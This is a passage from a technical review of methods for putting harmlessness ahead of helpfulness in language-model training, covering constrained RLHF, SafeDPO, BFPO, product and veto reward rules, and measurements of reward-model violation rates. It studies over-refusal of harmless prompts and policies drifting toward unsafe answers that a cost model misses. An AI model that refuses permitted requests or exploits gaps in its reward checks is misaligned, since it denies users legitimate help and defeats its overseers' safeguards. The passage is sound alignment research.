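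None of this removes the averaging problem. If half of 1,000 test responses have a cost of −3 and half have a cost of 2, the 90% upper bound on the average cost is about −0.4. The model therefore passes a test with a limit of zero, even though half of its responses are unsafe.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* derives a different guarantee from its fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. The reasoning is similar to that for choosing M in a score for separate levels of harmlessness. Breaking the limit can't raise the average reward by more than the range of possible rewards. If the penalty weight is at least that range divided by ε, the average cost can exceed the limit by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 10 and ε = 0.1, a weight of 100 is enough.

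The paper's theorem uses the largest absolute reward instead of the range. If rewards can run from −10 to 10, the range is 20, so the penalty weight would need to be twice what the theorem requires. For the experiments, the team chose a moderate weight by trial, without calculating the largest reward, so the proof may not cover the model they tested. The penalty also applies to the average cost, so costs of −3 and 2, which average −0.5, would incur no penalty.

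People who compared responses to 1,172 prompts judged the fixed-penalty model's response more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. They also judged the fixed-penalty model's response more helpful, by 602 to 503. But the team had replaced the cost model as well as the multiplier, so the comparison can't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Choosing the weight after training

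*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the constraint without changing the language model. Its method, LARA, samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. It calculates λ from a small set of calibration prompts. Because raising λ never raises the average cost of the ideal language model's responses, LARA can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. A developer who wants a stricter limit can calculate a new λ instead of retraining the language model.

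In tests with two small models, the chosen λ was close to the point where the average cost met the limit. Lower values pushed the cost over the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA did better than the other methods that leave the language model unchanged, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

GPT-4o-mini gave similar ratings to the selected responses whether λ was zero, the calibrated value or much higher. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the evaluation. A judge that mixes the criteria could miss a real trade-off. The ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that λ changed the models' scores more than it changed how harmful the responses were.

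LARA uses one λ for every prompt and limits only the average cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. The average can also exceed the limit if users ask more dangerous questions than the calibration set contains.

### Errors in the cost model

All these methods act on predicted harm. The experiments with HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA trained their cost models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, without the safety labels that set zero as the border between safe and unsafe. The data therefore don't determine the zero point or how costs compare between prompts. HC-RLHF's guarantee that the average cost is below zero is mathematically sound, but the data don't establish that zero means safe. The shares of safe responses in the RAD results are in doubt for the same reason.

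*Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested how well Safe RLHF's original cost model recognises safe responses. On 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model marked only 94 as safe, and experts agreed with 86 of those. The paper's own cost model marked 786 as safe, and experts agreed with 714. Safe RLHF's cost model must therefore have rejected at least 628 responses that experts considered safe. In one example, it marked a refusal to help someone steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the method "dangerous and unethical".

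A dependence on alarming words explains the cost model's errors better than the Bradley–Terry part of its loss, which the paper blames. The paper argues that five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero merely because other responses are safer. But the loss in Safe RLHF includes both responses' safety labels with every comparison, so the ten comparisons come with 20 label terms. If all five responses are safe and the model can set each cost freely, that loss keeps all five costs below zero.

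A cost model can make a language model less helpful by rejecting safe responses, or undermine the priority by accepting unsafe ones. Training can magnify even a rare mistake. Suppose a reference model answers a dangerous prompt with refusals 50% of the time, unsafe answers that the cost model detects 49% of the time, and unsafe answers that it misses 1% of the time. The unsafe answers have a reward of 3 and the refusals a reward of 0. A perfectly enforced limit on every response removes the answers that the cost model detects, so it marks all the remaining responses as safe. But the policy formula still increases the share of unsafe answers that the cost model misses, from 1% of responses to 29% with β = 1, or to 89% with β = 0.5.

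## Can the priority be written into the labels or the way scores are combined?

Developers can write a safety-first priority into the labels by flagging each response as safe or unsafe and using those flags to decide which response wins. They can also combine the scores with a formula in which a high helpfulness score doesn't count if the response is unsafe. Both approaches depend on accurate flags or safety scores. Some published formulas still let helpfulness make up for a small loss of safety, and the strictest labels have produced language models that refuse more harmless requests.

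### Relabelling pairs with safety first

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* includes a baseline that labels the more helpful response as preferred if both are safe, and the more harmless one otherwise. The rule is a shorter version of the sequence of tests that HERON's program applied to traffic signals.

| Pair | More helpful | More harmless | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
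| Two safe ways to clean a bathroom, one mild and one effective | Effective | Mild | Effective |
| Correct first aid for a burn (safe) and a dangerous home remedy (unsafe) | First aid | First aid | First aid |
| A refusal to break into an email account (safe) and a working method (unsafe) | Working method | Refusal | Refusal |
| A working method and a botched one (both unsafe) | Working method | Botched method | Botched method |

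The cleaning answers tie on safety because the flags have only two levels, so the rule strictly separates safe responses from unsafe ones but does not distinguish degrees of safety among the safe ones. If the harmlessness ranking always places safe responses above unsafe ones, the rule puts all responses to a prompt in one consistent order, which a single score can represent.

The team trained language models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO) and compared them with four alternatives, including Safe RLHF, Reward Soup and BFPO. Reward Soup trains one model on a helpfulness reward and another on a harmlessness reward, then merges their parameters. BFPO, from *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024), uses safety flags to set a target gap for each pair.

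The fourth was the team's own method, preference vectors. It trains two copies of a model on helpfulness labels, one with the labels as given and one with them reversed, and two more on harmlessness labels in the same way. Subtracting the parameters of each reversed copy from those of its counterpart gives one vector for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The developer multiplies each vector by a weight and adds both to the starting model. Changing these weights takes seconds and needs no retraining, but the method gives neither quality priority over the other.

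These are the results for Llama 3.1-8B:

| Method | Helpfulness, by reward model | Harmlessness, by cost model | Harmlessness, by GPT-4o | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 5.94 | 6.5% |
| Safety-first labels | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

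The cost model's harmlessness score is the average cost with its sign reversed, so the model trained on safety-first labels had an average cost on the unsafe side of zero. The same was true for the two other starting models, so correctly ordered labels were not enough to make these models safe. On a tool that rates toxic wording, the safety-first Llama 3.1 model scored better than the models trained with other methods, so its unsafe answers were probably polite. The paper's human evaluation did not include the safety-first baseline.

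### SafeDPO's equivalence claim

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, reported much better results with almost the same labels. They start with pairs in which raters have chosen the more helpful response, and use the safety flags as follows:

- If the more helpful response is safe, they keep the label.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the label.
- If both responses are unsafe, they discard the pair.

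The first three pairs in the earlier table keep the same winners, and the fourth is dropped. Kim and colleagues then train the language model with DPO.

They claim that this procedure has the same ideal solution as maximising helpfulness, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, while never writing an unsafe response. That constraint is stricter than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. The ideal solution gives every unsafe response a probability of zero and applies the usual formula to the safe ones, with helpfulness as the reward.

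The claim rests on four assumptions:

- For every prompt, the reference model writes safe responses with at least some fixed probability δ. Kim and colleagues consider this mild because a refusal is always possible.
- Helpfulness rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- Raters' choices of the more helpful response follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The safety flags are correct.

The proof first subtracts a finite penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response, then lets C grow. To keep the share of unsafe responses at or below ε, it is enough that

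C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β ln((1 − ε)/ε)

If rewards range over 10 points, β is 0.1, δ is 1% and ε is 0.1%, a penalty of 11.15 is enough. As with the weight M for separate levels of harmlessness, the penalty mainly has to exceed the range of helpfulness.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite penalty to explain why swapping labels works. Suppose the labels still mark the more helpful response, but an unsafe response loses C points. The ideal gap between an unsafe response and a safe one is then the helpfulness gap minus C. If raters find the unsafe response more helpful 90% of the time, the helpfulness gap is 2.20. With C = 2, the unsafe response is still 0.20 ahead, but with C = 5 it is 2.80 behind. A penalty larger than every helpfulness gap would put the safe response ahead in all such pairs, but large values of C make training unstable. Swapping the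 labels gives the same winners without a large number in the loss.

Training approaches the solution in the equivalence but never reaches it, because after relabelling the safe response beats the unsafe one every time, which makes the ideal gap between their scores infinite. To widen the gap sooner, Kim and colleagues subtract a margin Δ from it in the loss. The HelpSteer2 team also used a margin, but Kim and colleagues apply theirs only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They prove that Δ doesn't change the ideal solution. This holds when the flags are correct, because the ideal gap is then infinite with or without a margin.

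### What the swapped pairs contribute

One of Kim and colleagues' baselines almost isolates the effect of conflict pairs, in which the safe response is less helpful. It discards every pair in which the more helpful response is unsafe, so it keeps the same pairs as SafeDPO except for the ones SafeDPO swaps. With a margin of 10 for both methods, a cost model classified 62.1% of the baseline's responses as safe, compared with 97.2% of SafeDPO's. Most of what the SafeDPO model learned about safety therefore came from conflict pairs.

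The swapped pairs also lowered helpfulness from 8.8 to 4.9, on a scale where 0 is the starting model and 10 is a model trained only for helpfulness. Some of that loss is intended, because the helpfulness labels reward detailed answers to dangerous requests. When people judged responses to 100 test questions, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF were nearly level:

| Model | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
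| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The stricter rule led SafeDPO to refuse more safe prompts than Safe RLHF on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. On the unsafe prompts, SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers, while Safe RLHF gave 31.

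It is unclear why SafeDPO did so much better than the preference vectors paper's safety-first baseline. The two papers used the same cost model to judge safety but different prompts and starting models. The baseline had no margin, although Kim and colleagues report a high share of safe responses even without one (Δ = 0). The baseline also kept pairs in which both responses were unsafe, which may have taught the model to write the milder of two harmful answers when it should have refused. Neither paper tests that explanation separately.

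### BFPO's targets

BFPO keeps the more helpful response first in every pair and uses the flags to set how far ahead or behind it should be. Its loss is

loss = (h − t/τ)²

t = 1.5 × (1 if the more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful response is safe) − α

Here h is the change, relative to the reference model, in the log odds of writing the more helpful response instead of the other. The number τ controls how far the language model may move from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiment.

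| More helpful response | Less helpful response | t with α = 0.5 | t with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A negative target favours the less helpful response. With α = 0.5, the intended order from best to worst is therefore safe and helpful, safe and unhelpful, unsafe and unhelpful, then unsafe and helpful. The paper's text describes a negative α as useful, but in this formula it would favour the more helpful of two unsafe responses. Anyone who copies the method should use the positive value from the experiments.

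Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one sets a finite target for the gap, so the gap isn't pushed towards infinity even when safe responses always win. But the targets can't all be met at once. Zhang and colleagues tested four options which, from most to least helpful, were safe, unsafe, safe and unsafe. The targets put the first 0.5 above the third and the third 1.0 above the fourth. Together these would put the first 1.5 above the fourth, but the target for that pair is only 1.0.

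If all pairs appear equally often, the best compromise gives the four options scores of 0.625, −0.625, 0.375 and −0.375. These scores rank the options correctly, and the model in Zhang and colleagues' test learned that ranking. But with τ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the two unsafe options would still make up 27% of the output. With τ = 0.1, they would make up less than 0.01%.

The shift α separates unsafe responses from one another, and it can also keep them all below the safe ones. Suppose only the most helpful of ten responses is unsafe. With α = 0, every target that compares it with a safe response puts the safe one higher, but the scores that best fit all the targets together are −0.45 for the unsafe response and −0.55 and −0.75 for the two least helpful safe ones. A very helpful unsafe response can therefore outrank a safe one even though no label favours it. With α = 0.5 this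 can't happen if all pairs appear equally often, because the lowest safe response always scores at least 0.5 more than the highest unsafe one.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of helpfulness and safety data and measured how often it responded harmlessly to requests for harmful content.

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the mixed labels | 39.7% | 14.7 |
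| IPO on the mixed labels | 89.8% | 13.2 |
| BFPO | 95.2% | 13.3 |
| BFPO with α = 0 | 92.9% | 12.8 |
| BFPO with α = 0 and unbalanced batches | 88.8% | 15.6 |

IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, also uses a squared loss but ignores the safety flags, so most of the improvement over DPO seems to come from the shape of the loss. Without the shift and the balanced batches, BFPO was more helpful than IPO but no safer. BFPO's advantage also did not carry over to the preference vectors tests, where both the cost model and GPT-4o rated it the least harmless method.

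### Rules for combining two scores

A developer with separate safety and helpfulness scores can put the priority into the formula that combines them, without changing the labels. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and a user asks how thieves steal cars. A language model can write a broad overview, a more detailed answer that slightly breaks the safety policy, or full instructions.

| Rule | Overview (safety 1, helpfulness 0.4) | Detailed answer (0.6, 0.9) | Full instructions (0, 1) |
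|---|---|---|---|
| Safety + helpfulness | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 × safety + helpfulness | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Threshold: helpfulness if safety is at least 0.5, otherwise safety − 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Product: safety × helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Veto: helpfulness if safety is 1, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

#### Thresholds and sums

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is an early example of a threshold rule. According to Zhang and colleagues, its developers trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and used the safety score as a threshold for the helpfulness score. Under such a rule, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score below the threshold, but even a large drop in safety doesn't lower the combined score if it stays above the threshold.

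A threshold rule must also score failing responses below passing ones. If the rule in the table gave failing responses their plain safety score, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.45 would beat the overview, which gets 0.4. Subtracting 1 prevents this by keeping every failing response below zero.

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) use a language model to judge whether a response satisfies each rule in a set. Lyu and Rahmani explain in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) that the method combines the resulting probabilities using fitted weights, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a complement to the ordinary reward. If developers add weighted rules to an ordinary reward, enough helpfulness can outweigh a broken rule unless the rule's weight exceeds the whole range of the other terms. The same applies to a calibrated weight on cost,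 like the one in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

#### OpenAI's product rule

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward OpenAI used in safety training for GPT-5. The reward is the product of two scores, each between 0 and 1. One model scores safety, with 0 for a severe or definite violation and 1 for full compliance with the policy, and another scores helpfulness.

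The paper states the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the formula is strict only when the safety score is 0, which no amount of helpfulness can offset. Helpfulness can make up for a borderline violation, as the detailed answer about car theft shows. A response with half the safety score of another still gets the higher combined score if it is more than twice as helpful.

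Multiplying the scores can also give a higher reward to an answer that risks severe harm. Suppose a safe answer has a helpfulness of 0.7, and a fuller answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a 20% chance of a severe violation, which scores zero for safety. If the fuller answer otherwise gets a safety score of 1, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This is higher than the safe answer's 0.7, so training favours the fuller answer. A completely useless safe response also gets zero, the same as the worst violation, whereas a strict priority would rank the useless response higher.

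Yuan and colleagues reduce these problems by giving a refusal credit for helpfulness if it explains the reason for refusing and offers useful alternatives. If that brings its helpfulness to 0.7, no response with a safety score below 0.7 can beat it, because helpfulness can't exceed 1.

The approach partly answers the criticism that safety rules cause needless refusals. OpenAI's earlier training taught models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Its o3 model gave full calculations for igniting a firework compound at a distance when the request sounded technical, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious. The new training focuses on the answer instead of the intent, so a model can give general guidance and leave out the dangerous details.

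In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new training made answers safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Answers to clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests were about as safe as before. Mistakes were also less severe, and safe answers were more helpful. But the comparison changed both the reward and the example answers used in training, so it doesn't show how multiplying scores compares with using a threshold or a veto.

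#### Vetoes

Multiplying scores lets helpfulness make up for a borderline violation, and a veto removes that trade-off. For example, a judge might grade responses with a rubric, or checklist, in which failing one critical item, such as "does not reveal a private address", cancels the points for everything else. But the judge has to decide exactly what counts as a failure, and a tiny difference near the border can eliminate a response's whole reward.

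A veto also gives all failing responses the same reward. If every response the language model tries for a prompt fails, the reward doesn't show which was closest to acceptable. SafeDPO has the same problem because it discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. A graded safety score can favour the milder failure, unless all the responses score zero.

### When the safety flags are wrong

The main objection to hard rules is that they magnify the effect of flagging errors, whether a person or a model makes them. If a safe response is wrongly flagged, a weighted sum deducts a fixed number of points, but a veto or a swap makes the response lose however good it is otherwise.

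How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated. Suppose raters always consider a full answer to a certain kind of harmless question more helpful than a refusal. A classifier wrongly flags some of the full answers as unsafe, so SafeDPO swaps those labels. The table shows the best-fitting reward gap, with positive numbers favouring the full answer.

| Full answers wrongly flagged | Gap with no margin | Gap with a margin of 10 |
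|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| 60% | −0.41 | −9.3 |

A few scattered mistakes do little damage, even with a large margin. But once the classifier flags more than a third of one kind of answer, the margin makes refusal the favoured response, and once it flags more than half, the preference for refusal becomes overwhelming. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time might make most of its errors on medical questions.

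The margin Δ helps when the classifier misses harm. If the classifier fails to flag 5% of the working methods for breaking into an email account, those methods keep their labels as winners. The refusal's lead is then 2.94 without a margin, the same as with a 5% rate of rater lapses, and 12.9 with a margin of 10. So when flags contain errors, Δ does change the ideal solution, strengthening both the intended priority and any systematic bias towards refusal.

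#### Unreliable flags in practice

The flags in public data may be very unreliable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. The preference labels marked the safer of two responses, which could still be harmful. Only 16.0% of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, and the filter removed the rest. In HH-RLHF, GPT-4o-mini classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, and only 8.0% of the pairs remained after filtering.

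GPT-4o-mini may have flagged too many responses as unsafe. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that general instruction-following models tend to do this when used as safety classifiers. With flags like GPT-4o-mini's, SafeDPO would discard more than four fifths of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

Lyu and Rahmani's own method shows how a sharp border can produce refusals. A language model records attributes of each prompt and response, such as the topic and whether the user asks for a method. Eight fixed rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts, and the response with the higher verdict wins:

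1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

"Chemistry and biology" counts as a sensitive topic, and any useful answer to a request for a method on a sensitive topic counts as harmful compliance, even if the purpose is educational. If the model assigns that topic to a student's question about how to do a titration, a correct answer gets the lowest verdict and a refusal gets the second highest.

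Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 pairs labelled this way. It refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts, but also 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. They respond to the problem of mistaken labels by noting that developers can inspect the attributes and rules that produced each label. Someone still has to notice an error, but a developer can then trace it to its source, such as the rule that penalized the chemistry answer, change that rule and recompute the labels without running the language model again.

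#### Other ways to limit the damage

Another reply is to use a second source of judgement. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reversed up to 40% of the training labels. DPO's performance fell sharply, while a method that also used an independent reward model held up best at every error rate. But reversing labels at random doesn't reproduce a classifier's systematic mistakes, and a second model would help less if it made the same mistakes.

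A safety-first rule can't be the only cause of over-refusal, because ordinary DPO, which doesn't use safety flags, also increases it. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and found that both SafeDPO and ordinary DPO made them very resistant to harmful requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones and worse at general tasks.

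Cherednichenko and Klypa criticize DPO's loss because it depends only on the gap between two responses. Training can therefore widen the gap while making both responses less likely, including the one raters preferred. Their alternative, Suan, penalizes changes in the probability of each response separately. It also pushes less hard on pairs the model already gets right, whereas SafeDPO's margin pushes harder. Suan came close to DPO's level of safety, with fewer needless refusals and better answers. But it has no rule that puts safety first, so any priority the model learns has to come from the labels.

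## How do priority violations show up in learned rewards?

A violation occurs on a conflict pair when a reward model gives the higher score to the response that the guideline ranks lower. Researchers have found reward models that often score dangerous answers above refusals, and agreeable falsehoods above corrections. But the raters for those models had no written order of priorities, so the results show that criteria conflict without measuring how often a model violates a stated priority. In some of the same tests, models made the opposite error and scored a refusal above a good answer to a harmless question.

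### Measuring the violation rate

The violation rate is the share of conflict pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the response that ranks lower under the guideline. To calculate it, a developer needs test pairs rated separately on each criterion, because the ratings identify the conflict pairs.

Overall accuracy can hide a high violation rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test pairs are conflict pairs, and a reward model ranks 80% of the other 950 pairs correctly but only 20 of the 50 conflict pairs. Its overall accuracy is 78% and its violation rate is 60%. If it ranked all 50 conflict pairs correctly, the violation rate would fall to zero, but overall accuracy would rise only to 81%.

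The violation rate also depends on which conflict pairs the developer collects. If the score has a fixed exchange rate, violations will be rare when the lower-ranked response is slightly more helpful and common when it is much more helpful. In the earlier example with a 5% lapse rate, violations begin at a helpfulness lead of three steps. Developers should therefore report the violation rate separately for small and large leads. If violations are equally common at every lead, an exchange rate probably isn't the cause.

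### Four causes of an apparent violation

| Cause | Example | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater lapse | A rater told to put harmlessness first prefers a working method for breaking into an email account to a refusal | Repeated choices on the same pair, most of which favour the refusal |
| Permitted exception | A rater prefers the strong bathroom cleaner because the guideline lets much more help outweigh a slight harm | A record of how large the rater thought each difference was, and how high the stakes |
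| Disputed safety label | Raters disagree about whether a neutral account of how burglars work is safe | Several independent safety labels for each response |
| Error of the reward model | Raters consistently prefer the refusal, but the working method scores higher | Reliable labels on pairs the model did not train on |

The developer should check the safety label first, because a pair isn't clearly a conflict pair if independent raters disagree about which response is safer. The developer can then check whether an exception applied. If neither a doubtful label nor an exception explains the score, and careful raters keep choosing the higher-ranked response, the score is wrong.

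When raters fail to follow the priority on one pair, the lapse can affect scores on other pairs, because lapses help set the model's exchange rate between helpfulness and the prioritized value. To find out whether lapses caused a violation, the developer could correct them in the training data and fit the reward model again. If the violation disappears, the lapses caused it; otherwise, the cause may be the model's features or a shortage of conflict pairs in training.

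Few datasets contain enough information for these checks. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each label covers either helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The disagreements include both careless choices and honest differences of opinion. Honest differences were likely, since the crowdworkers mostly used their own definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness.

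Finer distinctions in harm probably produce more disputed labels. In *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade responses and then asked people to judge a sample of the pairs. People agreed with GPT-4 on 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench. RewardBench pairs a refusal with a harmful answer, while RMB also compares responses that are both harmless. A reward model that always agreed with these people would appear wrong on 22% of RMB's harmlessness pairs.

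### Training on one criterion and testing on the other

Anthropic's team collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels through different tasks. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the team treated as the less preferred of the two.

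The team then trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness labels to all harmlessness labels in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of label did far worse than chance on the other kind.

If helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated, the helpfulness-trained model's accuracy on harmlessness pairs would have been about 50%. It was far below that, so the model usually gave the higher score to the more harmful response. Many of the harmlessness pairs must therefore have been conflict pairs, or at least been scored as if they were. The effect isn't always this strong, since Siththaranjan and colleagues' harmlessness-only model did about as well as chance on helpfulness pairs.

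Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on tests of both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. The researchers also multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by a weight. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

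The team suggests that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly. Such a model would reward help on ordinary requests and refusal on harmful ones. It could get clear cases right without the very large weight on harmlessness that a plain sum needs. But the two test sets also contain different kinds of conversation, so a model can do well on both by recognising which kind it has been given. Good results on both are therefore little evidence of how it would score responses to an ordinary request when one of them is harmful.

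Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data slightly worsened calibration. Models trained only on helpfulness predicted crowdworkers' choices with about the right confidence. Models trained on both were slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response more often than the score gap implied.

### A closer look at 54 small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated this kind of experiment and examined the networks themselves. They trained six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF labels for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They used three random seeds for each combination of model and labels, which gave 54 reward models.

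The table shows average accuracy on pairs that set a refusal against an answer.

| Test | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal should win | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests, refusal should win | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts, refusal should win | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts, answer should win | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

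The models trained only on harmlessness labels favoured the refusal for 98.7% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but also for 94.2% of the safe ones. They had learned to reward refusals almost regardless of the request. The models trained only on helpfulness labels also hardly distinguished the two kinds of prompt, favouring the refusal for 11.5% of the unsafe ones and 8.6% of the safe ones.

Only the models trained on both distinguished sharply between safe and unsafe prompts, with refusals scoring higher for 86.1% of unsafe prompts and 36.1% of safe ones. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of XSTest prompts was 75%, compared with about 52% for each of the other models. However, as Tanwar and Atanasova stress, the mixed models often did worse than a model trained for the criterion being tested.

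On dangerous requests, the mixed models scored the dangerous answer higher 58.4% of the time. Under a guideline that put harmlessness first, each of these cases would count as a violation. The violation rate on offensive requests would be 13%, so a developer who measured only one kind of harm could badly misjudge the reward model.

In the SmolLM2 family, larger models lost less accuracy when trained on both criteria instead of one. On new HH-RLHF pairs, the smallest model got about 70% right when trained on either criterion alone and 64.4% when trained on both. The largest got about 74% and 73.2%. This fits Anthropic's finding that larger models handle mixed labels better, although the GPT-2 models, the other family tested, showed no such trend.

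#### What "retention" counts

Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how much the mixed models kept of what the single-criterion models had learned. They took the test items that at least one single-criterion model got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This "retention" averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests.

The retention calculation includes items on which the two single-criterion models disagree, where the mixed model has to follow one model on some items and the other on the rest. It also includes lucky guesses, and retention would average 0.50 if all three models guessed at random on pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that mixing erased about 40% of what the models had learned.

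Some of the lowest figures come from tests with a deliberately attractive wrong answer. On one such test, the harmlessness-only models were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%, and retention was 0.24. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deceptive answers. But on an easy test of ordinary instructions, the harmlessness-only models picked the better response only 18% of the time. They may have given lower scores to whatever looked helpful, which helps only when the attractive answer is wrong.

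Even when the mixed models ranked responses correctly, their scores were more tightly clustered around zero. Smaller gaps between scores give a language model a weaker training signal towards the better response.

#### Neurons that serve both criteria

To see where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova found the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. They then set those neurons to zero, a procedure called ablation, and retested the model.

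Ablation lowered the harmlessness-only models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points. It lowered the helpfulness-only models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised their accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5 points. On XSTest, ablating the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy by 27 points on unsafe prompts and raised it by 27 points on safe ones. These equal changes suggest that ablation weakened a general preference for refusals and that the neurons don't detect harm in the request.

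About half of the selected neurons were the same for both criteria, compared with 30% when the researchers picked neurons at random from the same layers. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons selected for only one criterion lowered scores by about 1 point or less.

The last experiment tested whether the shared neurons function the same way for both criteria. The researchers copied these neurons' activations from a single-criterion model into the mixed model, a method called activation patching. They scored a test +1 if copying from the helpfulness model and from the harmlessness model changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 if the directions were opposite. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness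 tests, the averages were −0.04 and 0.09.

The evidence that the two criteria compete for the same neurons is fairly strong for harmlessness tests but weak for helpfulness tests. Some opposition was expected on the harmlessness tests anyway, because one source model almost always favours refusals and the other almost never does.

All of these models are very small by current standards, and nobody told the HH-RLHF crowdworkers which criterion came first. The experiments show how two sets of labels interfere in one score, but not whether labels that followed a strict priority would interfere less.

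### What people choose without a stated priority

Some violations could come directly from the raters. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, gives an idea of what people choose without guidelines. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at votes there between a response that an automatic filter flagged as toxic and an unflagged response, which was often a refusal. The toxic response won 50.9% of these votes and lost 28.0%, and the rest were ties.

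*Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that arena votes do not clearly encourage less harmful responses, whereas two other sets of human preferences do. A reward model trained on arena votes could therefore predict its raters perfectly and still favour toxic answers. Neither result measures rater lapses, because the voters were free to choose whatever they liked.

Experts with patients' safety in mind might choose differently. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians who compared answers to medical questions without knowing which language model had written them. The clinicians also rated each answer from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had a clinician's choice and the same clinician's ratings of both answers.

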